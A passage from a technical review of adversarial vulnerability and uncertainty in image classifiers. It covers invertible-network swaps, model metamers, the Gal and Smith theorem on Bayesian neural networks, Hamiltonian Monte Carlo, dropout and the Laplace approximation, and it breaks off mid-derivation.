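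The directions that a matrix maps to zero form its null space. With $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, the null space has at least $n - m$ dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so within each linear region of a ReLU network with a thousand logits, at least 149,528 dimensions have no effect on the logits. Crossing into another region changes the matrix and its null space. Experiments are needed to find out what the null-space directions look like, since some may only change the lighting.

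### Taking the logits from one image and the rest from another

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built a network with as many outputs as inputs, whose input can be computed exactly from its outputs. The first outputs, $z_s$, are the logits, and the rest, $z_n$, are not used for classification. On ImageNet its error was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG-19, a standard convolutional network.

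Running such a network backwards gives direct access to what the classifier ignores. One takes $z_s$ from one image and $\tilde z_n$ from another, and computes

$$x' = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde z_n)$$

The result looked like the second image, sometimes with coloured artefacts, but had exactly the same logits as the first, and so the same probabilities for all thousand ImageNet classes. A gradient search produced similar images for an ordinary residual network, with approximately matching logits, so the effect doesn't depend on invertibility.

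Jacobsen and colleagues also trained an invertible network to classify points on two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. It classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly. But in a slice of the input space through a point made by swapping, one could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

Most of the swapped images clearly depict an object of another class, so they aren't garbage. They still show that the logits constrain an image's appearance very little. The paper attributes this to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence about it. On MNIST, a second classifier that saw only $z_n$ had an error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the logits' 0.39%.

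The proposed remedy trains this second classifier alongside the network. For an image with label $y$, the new loss is

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\big[-\log p_y(z_s) + \log q_y(z_n)\big]$$

where $p$ is the softmax of the logits and $q$ is the second classifier, with weights $\phi$. The second classifier learns to read the label from $z_n$, while the network learns to remove the label from it. After this training, swapping $z_n$ on MNIST changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was. The second classifier's error rose to 27.7%, and the error of the logits stayed at 0.38%.

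A classifier can still identify the digit from $z_n$ 72% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so a lot of label information remains, although Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they removed most of it. Their proof that the remedy works assumes that none is left. In another test, they added to each digit a pixel whose position gave away the class, then removed the pixel at test time. The new loss still left the invertible network with an error of 35%, down from 57%. They didn't test whether the loss lowers confidence on static, and no part of the loss trains the network to do so.

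### Matching a photograph from noise

Two colours that differ physically but look identical to people are called metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, extend the idea to networks. They record the activations $A$ that a photograph produces at a chosen stage of a network. Then they start from nearly grey noise and change its pixels by gradient descent, for 24,000 steps, to reduce the mismatch

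$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

where $A'$ are the activations of the changed image. Feather and colleagues kept an image only if its activations matched more closely than those of a million random pairs of training images, and if the network gave it the photograph's label.

The four-pixel classifier shows why this search can produce static. Suppose the search starts from the noise $(0.8, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$ and has to reach the features 1.2 and 0.2. The gradient always changes both pixels of a row equally, so the search ends at $(0.9, 0.3, 0.0, 0.2)$. The top pixels still differ by 0.6, as they did in the noise, because the features don't depend on that difference. In Jacobsen's swaps, the part of the image that doesn't affect the features comes from a second photograph, which probably explains why those results look natural.

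People then sorted the images into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and clock. Each participant saw 400 images for 0.3 seconds each, some natural and the others metamers from various stages. The twelve image experiments had 270 participants, with 20 to 23 in each of the main ones.

| | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 16 | 793 words |
| Correct by guessing | 6.25% | 0.13% |
| Correct on natural examples, in laboratory pilots | 88.8% | 86.3% |
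| Metamers from early stages | mostly recognisable | mostly recognisable |
| Metamers from the latest stages | near chance | much less recognisable |

For all ten image networks in the first two experiments, people's recognition of the metamers fell from the early stages to the late ones, while the networks' own recognition stayed high. These networks included vision transformers and models trained on much larger datasets than ImageNet. MIT News reproduces a photograph of a bear alongside colourful static that a network also labelled a bear. The sound experiments, with 120 participants in total, used the same method on two networks that recognise words. Metamers from the late stages of these networks sounded like noise.

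Networks trained without labels gave similar results, so the labels alone can't be the cause. A reliance on texture can't be the cause either, since training on images with altered textures didn't help.

When a metamer closely matches a photograph's activations, the network is about as confident in its prediction for the metamer as for the photograph, and that confidence may not be high. AlexNet is often unsure about real photographs, so it would be less confident about many of its metamers than about images optimised for confidence, which it classifies with near-certainty. Metamers are most troubling when the network classifies the matched photograph with high confidence.

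### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training made metamers from late layers more recognisable in every image network that Feather and colleagues tested, though they were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect. People chose from 16 categories, so they could guess correctly from a badly distorted image, which makes recognition look better than it is. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to networks that take graphs as input. It also reports that adversarial training helped most and that no change fully removed the difference from human perception.

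Networks that were more robust to small perturbations didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet. One smoothed its activations before reducing their resolution, and the other began with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex. They were about equally robust to small perturbations and to fooling images, but the network with smoothing had much more recognisable metamers. A network can therefore pass a test with fooling images and still fail one with metamers.

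*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* reports that classifiers trained to resist perturbations up to a fixed size were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter the true class but not the output. This result can hold alongside the benefit of adversarial training, though the two seem to conflict. Training a network to give one answer throughout a small ball around each image removes some sensitivity to noise, but it causes errors if the true class changes inside the ball. The two experiments measure different invariances, and neither measures confidence on static in general.

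### Uncertainty before and after the matched layer

A perfect metamer is an extreme case of the overlap that Pearce and colleagues describe, so no score computed only from the matched activations can flag it. Bayesian averaging over later layers cannot flag it either. If the sampled networks share all their weights up to the matched layer, each gives the metamer and the photograph identical probabilities, so the mutual information is also identical.

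Uncertainty about the earlier weights could break the match. Two kinds of uncertainty are simple to test on the four-pixel classifier. In the first, every non-zero weight in the two features gets independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the second, the training data leave part of the weights undetermined. Suppose the two pixels in each row are equal in every training picture. The data then determine the sum of the two top-row weights in $h_1$ but not their difference, which keeps its prior distribution. The prior standard deviation of each of these two weights is 1, and all other weights are fixed. The average confidence is as follows.

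| $t$ | Top pixels | Fixed weights | Independent noise | Difference left to the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6, 0.6 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 0.4 | 1.0, 0.2 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 93% |
| 10 | 10.6, −9.4 | 99.3% | 90% | 53% |
| 100 | 100.6, −99.4 | 99.3% | 56% | 50% |

The independent noise lowers confidence only far outside the valid range. It spreads the gap between the logits in proportion to the length of the pixel vector, so static as bright as a photograph would get the same spread. The second kind works better because the weights are uncertain in the direction along which the training pictures never varied. The average weight difference is zero, so the averaged features ignore this direction, but the difference varies between individual weight samples. If the training pictures had varied along this direction without any effect on the label, the data would have constrained the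 difference to near zero, and the invariance would be justified.

This calculation shows that weight uncertainty in earlier layers can detect metamers in principle. In deep networks we have to approximate the distribution over weights, and an approximation that resembles independent noise might miss most metamers. Nobody seems to have published a test of early-layer weight uncertainty on metamers.

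A detector could also check the earlier activations directly. Feather and colleagues note that a metamer matched at a late stage generally has different activations from the original photograph at earlier stages. An attacker could match an earlier stage as well, but metamers from early stages tend to look like the photograph. However, the attacker only needs early activations that the detector accepts, rather than a full match.

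### Catching metamers by comparing networks

A simpler reply is that different networks have different metamers. In the four-pixel example, gradient descent on pictures with equal pixels in each row never changes the difference between the two top-row weights, so each network keeps the random difference it started with and ignores a slightly different direction. Feather and colleagues found something similar in large networks. Other models generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard residual network, and across 219 stages of the image models, the metamers that other models recognised were also the ones that people recognised. Feather and colleagues suggest using other models to screen for unrecognisable metamers.

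In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) searched for metamers that match several networks at once. The search takes ten steps on one network, then ten on the next, for 40,000 steps in total. With four convolutional networks, even the metamers from late layers became recognisable. An attacker who has to satisfy all four networks may therefore end up with a picture of the right object instead of a garbage input.

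The joint late metamers of four vision transformers, by contrast, were neither natural-looking nor recognisable, so comparing those four networks would probably not expose them. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with about 25 other networks and judged appearance with image metrics and examples. They did not run a new experiment on people.

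Both studies measure how often other networks give the expected label. This doesn't show how confident an ensemble would be, because the other networks could all agree on a different class. A usable detector would also have to accept real photographs on which the networks disagree, and neither study reports how often a detector would do so.

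## Sampled and approximate Bayesian networks on handwritten digits

Checking an image with several separately trained networks roughly approximates the averaging in a Bayesian neural network (BNN). Gal and Smith proved that an idealised BNN has no adversarial examples, including garbage inputs, and then tested real BNNs on handwritten digits. The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions, and the later dispute is mainly about whether any real network meets them.

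### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a two-class classifier whose output $p(x)$, the probability of class 1, is continuous in the input. No training input has both labels. A prediction is confident if $p > 1-\epsilon$ or $p < \epsilon$, again with $\epsilon = 0.1$.

An idealised BNN has to meet these conditions:

- Every network in the average gives each training point a probability of exactly 1 for its label. (A sigmoid can only approach 1, so this is already an idealisation.)
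- The same holds for every copy of a training point made by a transformation that leaves the label probabilities unchanged, such as a rotation of the concentric spheres. The training points and their copies form the augmented training set, which may be infinite.
- Each point of the augmented set has a ball around it in which the averaged prediction stays confident. Outside all these balls, the mutual information between the label and the weights is greater than $H(\epsilon)$.

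Here $H(\epsilon)$ is the entropy of a prediction that gives the two classes $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$:

$$H(0.1) = -0.1\ln 0.1 - 0.9\ln 0.9 \approx 0.230 + 0.095 = 0.325 \text{ nats}$$

A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two classes.

The balls exist because the averaged prediction is continuous. It equals 1 at a training point of class 1, so it stays above 0.9 within some radius of that point. The same argument works for class 0.

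Now take any input $x$. If it lies in a ball, the prediction is confident and agrees with the label of the training point at the centre. Balls with different labels can't overlap, because $p$ would have to be above 0.9 and below 0.1 at once. If $x$ lies outside all the balls, the mutual information $I(x)$ is above 0.325. It can never exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so

$$H(p(x)) \;\geq\; I(x) \;>\; 0.325$$

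The entropy of a two-class prediction is 0.325 at probabilities of 10% and 90%, and is higher only between them, so the confidence at $x$ is below 90%. Every input that gets a confident prediction therefore lies in a ball and gets the label of that ball's centre, which completes the proof.

Gal and Smith note that the proof extends to more classes, but with a higher threshold. With ten digits, a prediction of 90% for one digit can spread the remaining 10% evenly over the other nine, giving an entropy of $0.325 + 0.1\ln 9 \approx 0.545$ nats. The mutual information must therefore exceed 0.545 nats to rule out 90% confidence.

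### What the assumptions already contain

For garbage inputs, the theorem assumes that mutual information is above 0.325 outside the balls, and it follows from a single inequality that confidence there is below 90%. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they don't prove such a network exists. They also point out that the definition can't hold for every architecture, because it requires uncertainty to grow quickly enough with distance from the data.

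Low confidence alone does not meet the condition, because mutual information measures disagreement between the sampled networks and excludes the uncertainty within each one. If every network is certain of its answer, at least 10% of them must choose the less popular class. If each network gives its preferred class only 90%, at least 32% must prefer the less popular class. If every network gives both classes 50%, the mutual information is zero and the condition fails.

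No continuous classifier can satisfy the definition as literally stated. The surface of a ball isn't part of the ball, so some points on the edge of the confident regions lie outside all the balls, where the definition requires mutual information above 0.325. But $p$ is above 0.9 just inside such an edge (or below 0.1, for class 0), so by continuity the confidence on the edge is at least 90%. The entropy there is therefore at most 0.325, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. Extending the balls to where the correct class still gets 85% fixes this, with the requirement outside them unchanged. Predictions above 90% then still occur only inside balls and are still correct.

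A more serious gap is that the theorem sets no minimum distance between a ball for class 1 and a ball for class 0. The two could almost touch, and a tiny perturbation could then switch the classifier from one confident label to the other. Both labels count as correct in the proof because each matches the nearest centre. But the balls are defined by the classifier's own confidence, so a picture near the edge of a ball may not show the same digit as the picture at the centre.

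The sizes of the balls are less of a problem for garbage inputs. No ball can contain a training image of another class, which limits its size. Two black-and-white digits with 100 white pixels each are at most $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$ apart, while uniform static is about 16 from either. On MNIST, static would therefore lie outside every ball of an idealised BNN. The remaining question is whether real networks disagree enough about static.

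### Sampling weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Gal and Smith approximated the idealised network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a method for drawing weight settings from the distribution that the prior and the data imply, which is called the posterior. HMC assigns each setting $\omega$ a potential energy:

$$U(\omega) = -\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \omega) - \log p(\omega)$$

The energy is low for weights that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. HMC treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape with height $U$. It gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for many small steps using the gradient of $U$, and proposes the end point as the next sample. The steps introduce numerical errors that change the particle's total energy, so HMC accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for this change. In the long run, the samples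 follow the exact posterior.

A finite run only approximates that, and each step needs a gradient over the whole training set. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) ran a single chain of 100 iterations for small networks, which took several hours on eight data-centre GPUs.

### Uncertainty and density on Manifold MNIST

Checking whether uncertainty is high where data are rare requires knowing how rare each picture is. Gal and Smith built the Manifold MNIST dataset for this. They trained a variational autoencoder, whose encoder compresses a digit to two numbers and whose decoder turns any two numbers back into a picture. They kept the positions of the digits 0, 1 and 4 in this two-dimensional space and put a small Gaussian bump on each. The sum of the bumps is a known density. They drew 5,000 positions from it and decoded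 them into training pictures.

They then laid a regular grid over the two-dimensional space, decoded every grid point and measured the mutual information of a LeNet sampled with HMC. The mutual information was low where the density was high, rose away from the bumps, and correlated strongly with the log density. In a separate test on a deterministic LeNet, the density of images fell as an attack changed them, even while they still looked like the original digit.

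This is good evidence about pictures the decoder can produce. Some of them are unrecognisable, so the grid includes garbage. But the decoder's pictures form a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space, and nearly all static lies off that surface. Some pictures in the dataset are also ambiguous between two digits, which breaks one of the theorem's assumptions.

Gal and Smith next attacked the sampled network with the momentum iterative method, a gradient attack that won a competition in 2017. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.1 or 0.2. As a control, they added noise of the same size.

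| Largest pixel change | Network | Labels flipped by the attack | Labels flipped by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 14% | 10% |
| 0.1 | deterministic | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | HMC | 32% | 23% |
| 0.2 | deterministic | 97% | 3% |

At 0.2, the average entropy on changed pictures was above 0.5 with HMC and below 0.1 for the deterministic network. A prediction of 82% for one digit and 9% for each of the other two digits has an entropy of about 0.6 nats, so the sampled network typically favored one digit strongly without being certain.

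Gal and Smith conclude that the attack failed because it flipped only 9 percentage points more labels than noise did. But noise flipped 23% of the sampled network's labels and only 3% of the deterministic network's, so the sampled network handled noisy digits much worse. The attack may also have been weaker than it could have been, because it drew new weights for every gradient and so aimed each step at one sampled network instead of the average of many.

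### Dropout and its holes

HMC is too slow for large networks, so people often use dropout instead. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, originally to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time, runs the same picture through the network many times and averages the predictions. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, each run uses

$$\widehat{W} = W\,\mathrm{diag}(z_1, \dots, z_m)$$

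where each $z_i$ is 0 with the dropout probability and 1 otherwise. One can interpret this as variational inference, which chooses the member of a simple family of distributions that is closest to the posterior. The family here consists of one trained network with random gaps. All the sampled networks therefore share the weights in $W$, which limits how much they can disagree.

Gal and Smith mapped the uncertainty of a dropout network trained on MNIST and found holes, regions far from the training digits where the mutual information was close to zero. HMC gave clearly higher values in the same regions. Gal and Smith then used the holes in an attack that needs no gradients. The attack measures the network's uncertainty at every point on a grid over the autoencoder's two-dimensional space. It then selects the low-uncertainty points farthest from any training digit and decodes them into pictures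 that don't look like digits.

This search produced garbage images with more than 90% confidence at a rate of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for a gradient method. Each rate comes from about 15 images, so the difference is two or three images. If the counts were 11 and 9 out of 15, the 95% intervals would be 48% to 89% and 36% to 80%. The experiment shows that garbage images that get high confidence are easy to find in a dropout network, but it is too small to show which method finds them more often.

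Averaging several dropout networks trained from different random starting weights filled some of the holes, leaving fewer open than an average of several deterministic networks did. An ensemble of four dropout networks was also somewhat harder to attack with small perturbations. At a maximum pixel change of 0.175, the attack flipped 79% of labels, compared with 91% for a single dropout network. With five networks trained on photographs of cats and dogs, the AUROC for detecting altered pictures rose from 63% to 77%. Gal and Smith give no success rate for the latent-space search against the ensemble, so its added protection against garbage inputs is unmeasured.

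### What simple approximations can't represent

Gaps in the uncertainty can come from the approximation itself. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one numerical output. Suppose dropout applies only to the hidden units, so the first layer's weights are fixed. If $a_i(x)$ is the value that enters hidden unit $i$ and $w_i$ is its random output weight, the variance of the output is

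$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \mathrm{Var}[b] + \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2$$

Each term in the sum is zero on one side of a hyperplane and grows quadratically on the other, so each term is convex, and so is the sum. On the line segment between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at the endpoints. If the network is confident at two clusters of training data, it must therefore be confident everywhere on the line segment between them.

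A similar limit applies to the mean-field approximation, which gives every weight its own independent Gaussian. If two points lie on opposite sides of the origin, the variance at any point between them that is closer to the origin can't exceed the sum of their variances. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at each cluster, it can reach at most 0.14 between them. HMC and an infinitely wide network, for which exact inference is possible, both gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters, so the low uncertainty came from the approximations and not from the Bayesian model.

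With two hidden layers, both approximations can in principle represent any continuous pattern of uncertainty on a bounded region. But Foong and colleagues found that training often didn't reach a good solution and that similar gaps remained. LeNet has more than one hidden layer, so the proof doesn't cover the holes that Gal and Smith found, although the training failures may well explain them. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compared dropout with a BNN and a Gaussian process on simple regression problems. Dropout sometimes gave less uncertainty away from the training data than on it, whereas the other two methods gave more.

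These results show limits of dropout and mean-field methods, but they don't show whether exact inference would produce the uncertainty the theorem assumes.

### Exact inference and the prior over functions

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that exact inference does not guarantee high uncertainty far from the training data. For example, suppose a model can represent only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. If the data come from $g$, a few observations are enough to rule out $h$, and the model then has no epistemic uncertainty anywhere, even where it has seen no data. This happens despite exact inference because the prior contains no other function that fits the data but disagrees with $g$ elsewhere.

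For real networks, the architecture and the prior over weights determine which functions are plausible before any data arrive. For the Gaussian processes that many networks approach as they grow wider, one can calculate the posterior exactly in regression. A kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance of the function's values at two inputs. After training on $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the variance at a new input is

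$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x, x) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x)\, k(x, x_i)$$

where the factors $\beta_i$ depend on the data and on $x$. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on distance:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Its first term, $k(x,x)$, is 1 everywhere, and the sum is large only near training points. With a single noiseless training point, the variance at distance $d$ is $1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$, which is 0.22 at half a lengthscale, 0.63 at one and 0.98 at two. This is close to what the theorem requires.

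The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network behaves differently. Its $k(x,x)$ changes from place to place, and the covariance of two inputs isn't a function of their distance. In two-dimensional tests by D'Angelo and Henning, the uncertainty did not follow the density of the data. Networks of ordinary width, sampled with HMC, gave similar pictures, as Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) had also reported in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*

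In ReLU networks without offsets, the logits grow in proportion to the input, which can make sampled networks agree even away from the training data. If all sampled networks favor the same class by 5 logits on a training digit, they all favor it by 10 when the digit is twice as bright, and averaging their predictions does not lower the confidence there.

D'Angelo and Henning used pairs of digits such as 0 and 1, with 1,000 training pictures and the labels −1 and 1 as regression targets. For an infinitely wide ReLU network, the most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Comparing these extremes exaggerates the overlap, but a detector that used uncertainty to reject every piece of clothing would also reject that digit.

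The proof still holds, but this objection challenges its premise that a BNN grows uncertain away from its data. Gal and Smith had acknowledged that this property depends on the kernel. They also wrote that earlier work had observed it in deep ReLU networks, a point on which the two papers disagree. Networks with sine or cosine units are better suited because these units lead to a kernel closely related to the RBF kernel. D'Angelo and Henning reproduced the RBF kernel's behaviour with such networks on low-dimensional problems, but they expect the link between uncertainty and data density to deteriorate severely as the number of dimensions grows, which would be a problem for images.

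They also see a conflict between good generalisation and high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. On data from a periodic function, a kernel that assumes the period had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. But the periodic kernel was also confident far outside the range of the data. In the theorem's terms, a shift by one period is a transformation that leaves the answer unchanged, so the shifted inputs belong to the augmented training set and may get confident predictions. That confidence is justified only if the function stays periodic beyond the range of the data. If it doesn't, the built-in invariance would produce the confident errors that the theorem rules out.

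### Dead pixels

Sampled networks can also be too uncertain about valid pictures. On strongly pixelated photographs from CIFAR-10, a residual network sampled with HMC was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a single trained network. On clean photographs, the sampled network was better by more than 5 percentage points. Izmailov and colleagues found similar drops in accuracy in small networks for digits. With brightness or fog added, one sampled network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ordinary networks stayed above 90%.

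The explanation starts with MNIST's dead pixels, which are near the border and black in every training picture. In a fully connected first layer, a weight attached to a dead pixel is multiplied by zero on every training picture, so it doesn't affect the fit and keeps its prior distribution, like the undetermined weights of the four-pixel classifier. Standard training with a penalty on large weights instead drives it to zero.

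The difference matters when the border pixels are no longer zero. If 64 dead pixels take the value 0.5, each hidden unit in a sampled network receives a random addition with a standard deviation $0.5\sqrt{64} = 4$ times that of the prior, while the units in a network trained in the standard way receive no addition. Izmailov and colleagues prove the same for any direction in which the training pictures never vary, and for the small patches that a convolutional layer processes. Noise typically moves pictures in such directions, which probably explains why it flipped 23% of labels for Gal and Smith's HMC network.

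This randomness is useful for garbage inputs. Static turns on the border pixels, and networks with random weights on those pixels should disagree about it. But the same weights spoil the prediction for a noisy 4, which is still a 4. To classify noisy digits and reject static, a network would have to treat noise on a digit as a transformation that leaves the label unchanged. Sampling the weights doesn't produce this invariance, so coverage drops.

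Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that allows only small first-layer weights along directions in which the training pictures hardly vary. It improved accuracy on most corrupted pictures. They did not measure confidence on static, but the prior removes much of the disagreement that static would otherwise cause between sampled networks, so it would probably make garbage harder to detect.

### Stronger attacks on sampled networks

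Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) challenged the experiments most directly in *Attacking Bayes*. At every step, they attacked the average prediction of ten weight samples instead of one sampled network at a time. HMC, the closest available method to exact inference, gave no protection against small perturbations. On MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.3, the accuracy of a convolutional network sampled with HMC fell from 99.26% to 0.57%, while that of a deterministic network of the same design fell from 99.34% to 1.10%.

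The earlier test on Manifold MNIST used smaller changes and only three digits, so it's unclear how much of the rise in success rate from 32% to nearly 100% comes from the better attack. But the earlier result is no longer good evidence that sampled networks resist attacks.

Feng and colleagues re-examined a companion paper by Smith and Gal, which had used dropout to detect altered pictures of cats and dogs. The code cropped the noisy control pictures wrongly, let information leak between test pictures, and applied the softmax twice. With two classes, a second softmax turns a certain prediction into 73%, which distorts the gradients that the attack needs. With these errors corrected, detection was no better than chance. Another group had reported 97% accuracy under attack for an HMC network on MNIST, but after corrections the accuracy was 2%.

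The test closest to garbage inputs mixed MNIST digits with an equal number of clothing pictures, about which the network should be uncertain. Feng and colleagues changed the clothing pictures by up to 0.3 per pixel to lower the network's uncertainty. They then rejected inputs in order of uncertainty and averaged the accuracy on the remaining inputs over all rejection rates. A perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejects all the digits first 12.5%.

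| Method | Unchanged clothing | Altered clothing |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| Dropout | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 83.9% | 18.0% |
| Function-space variational inference | 84.1% | 15.5% |

Function-space variational inference approximates the distribution over functions instead of weights. All four methods were close to perfect on unaltered clothing images. After the attack, even HMC did slightly worse than random rejection, and the others rejected mostly digits. The score is based on how inputs rank by uncertainty, so it doesn't directly measure confidence. But networks are nearly certain about most MNIST digits, so clothing images that rank below them in uncertainty must also get near-certain labels.

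HMC still did better than the approximations throughout. Under an attack on the digits themselves, designed to lower both accuracy and uncertainty, HMC scored 60%, compared with 18% to 27% for the other methods, so its uncertainty remained somewhat useful. The HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, and Feng and colleagues leave open how larger networks would behave.

Defenders of the theorem can reply that this network was not idealised, because it lacked some of the invariances of digits and its prior was not chosen to make uncertainty grow with distance. The theorem then stands, but they must give up the claim that HMC on an ordinary network comes close enough to the ideal. The clothing pictures are a counterexample to that claim on MNIST itself.

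### Approximate inference since 2025

*VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI in physics, still calls the exact posterior typically intractable for modern networks and lists variational inference, dropout and sampling as the practical options. The benchmark for the software library *probly* (2026) uses 100 weight samples from a mean-field Gaussian. For ImageNet, it centres the prior (standard deviation 0.05) and the starting distribution (0.001) on the weights of a pretrained network. The samples therefore start as near copies of one network, and how much their predictions on static differ depends on how far training spreads the samples out.

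In *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) say that samplers using small batches of data scale better than HMC, but that their samples are often too similar. They write each weight matrix as a product of several matrices, which changes the sampler's path and produces more varied networks. They report better results on unfamiliar pictures. More variety addresses the lack of disagreement between networks that causes holes, but it can't produce disagreement that the prior rules out.

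A table in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) still lists BNNs as "less sensitive" to adversarial attacks than classical networks, which conflicts with the measurements on MNIST. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) instead trains BNNs on attacked inputs, and its tests include the attack by Feng and colleagues that targets both accuracy and uncertainty together.

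The evidence for BNNs is better on unfamiliar inputs that nobody has optimised. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian detection scores with four deterministic ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With at most 5,000 training pictures, the Bayesian scores outperformed their deterministic counterparts. This fits the idea of epistemic uncertainty, since more weight settings remain plausible when there are fewer pictures. Manifold MNIST also had 5,000 training pictures, so its encouraging map of uncertainty comes from the same range of training set sizes, which favours BNNs.

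## A Gaussian distribution over the weights of a ReLU network

Sampling weights with HMC takes hours even for small networks. A faster way to get a distribution over weights is to train a network as usual and then place a Gaussian around the trained weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that this keeps the confidence of a two-class ReLU network below an upper bound, however far someone scales the input. A bound near 50% would solve the problem of scaled noise, but the bound can also be 99.99999%, depending on how wide the Gaussian is compared with the trained weights.

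### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation centres the Gaussian on the trained weights $\mu$ and derives its width from the curvature of the loss at that point. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight precisely and the Gaussian is narrow in its direction. If the loss is flat, the Gaussian stays about as wide as the prior. For a Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma_0^2$, the covariance of the weights is

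$$\Sigma = \Big(H + \tfrac{1}{\sigma_0^2} I\Big)^{-1}$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, summed over the training examples.

The simplest version treats only the last layer's weights $w$ as uncertain. The earlier layers then map each input $x$ to a fixed feature vector $\phi(x)$. With two classes, the network has one logit, $\langle w, \phi(x)\rangle$, which a sigmoid turns into a probability. Because $w$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the logit is also Gaussian, with mean $m = \langle\mu, \phi(x)\rangle$ and variance $v = \phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)$.

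The average of a sigmoid over a Gaussian has no exact formula, but a good approximation exists. The sigmoid of $a$ is close to $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and the factor makes the two slopes equal at zero. The average of $\Phi$ over a Gaussian does have an exact formula, and converting the result back to a sigmoid gives

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}v}}$$

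A logit of exactly 4 gives 98% confidence. If the logit has a mean of 4 and a variance of 10, $z$ is 1.8 and the confidence is 86%. Because $z$ and $m$ always have the same sign, the averaging never changes which of two classes the network predicts.

The method works on any trained network without retraining. For the residual network that Kristiadi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, computing the last-layer Gaussian took 23 seconds. Predictions for the test set then took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2, while versions that treat all layers as uncertain took 100 to 151 seconds.

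When the weights in all layers are uncertain, the logit is no longer a linear function of them, so the theory replaces the network with its tangent at the trained weights, $f_\theta(x) \approx f_\mu(x) + \langle d, \theta - \mu\rangle$, where $d$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights. This linearisation also helps in practice. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the plain Laplace approximation is known to underfit severely. One reason is that the Gaussian matches the loss only near the trained weights, so many sampled networks may fit the data badly. Using the tangent for prediction as well makes the predictions consistent with how the Gaussian was fitted.

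### Why the confidence stops rising

Far enough along a ray, the features are an affine function of the scaling factor, $\phi(\alpha x) = \alpha u + c$, because the earlier layers form a ReLU network. The mean logit therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The variance grows with $\alpha^2$, so the standard deviation also grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Dividing one by the other cancels $\alpha$, and $z$ approaches a constant:

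$$|z(\alpha x)| \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{|\langle\mu, u\rangle|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,u^\top\Sigma\,u}} \;\leq\; \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}$$

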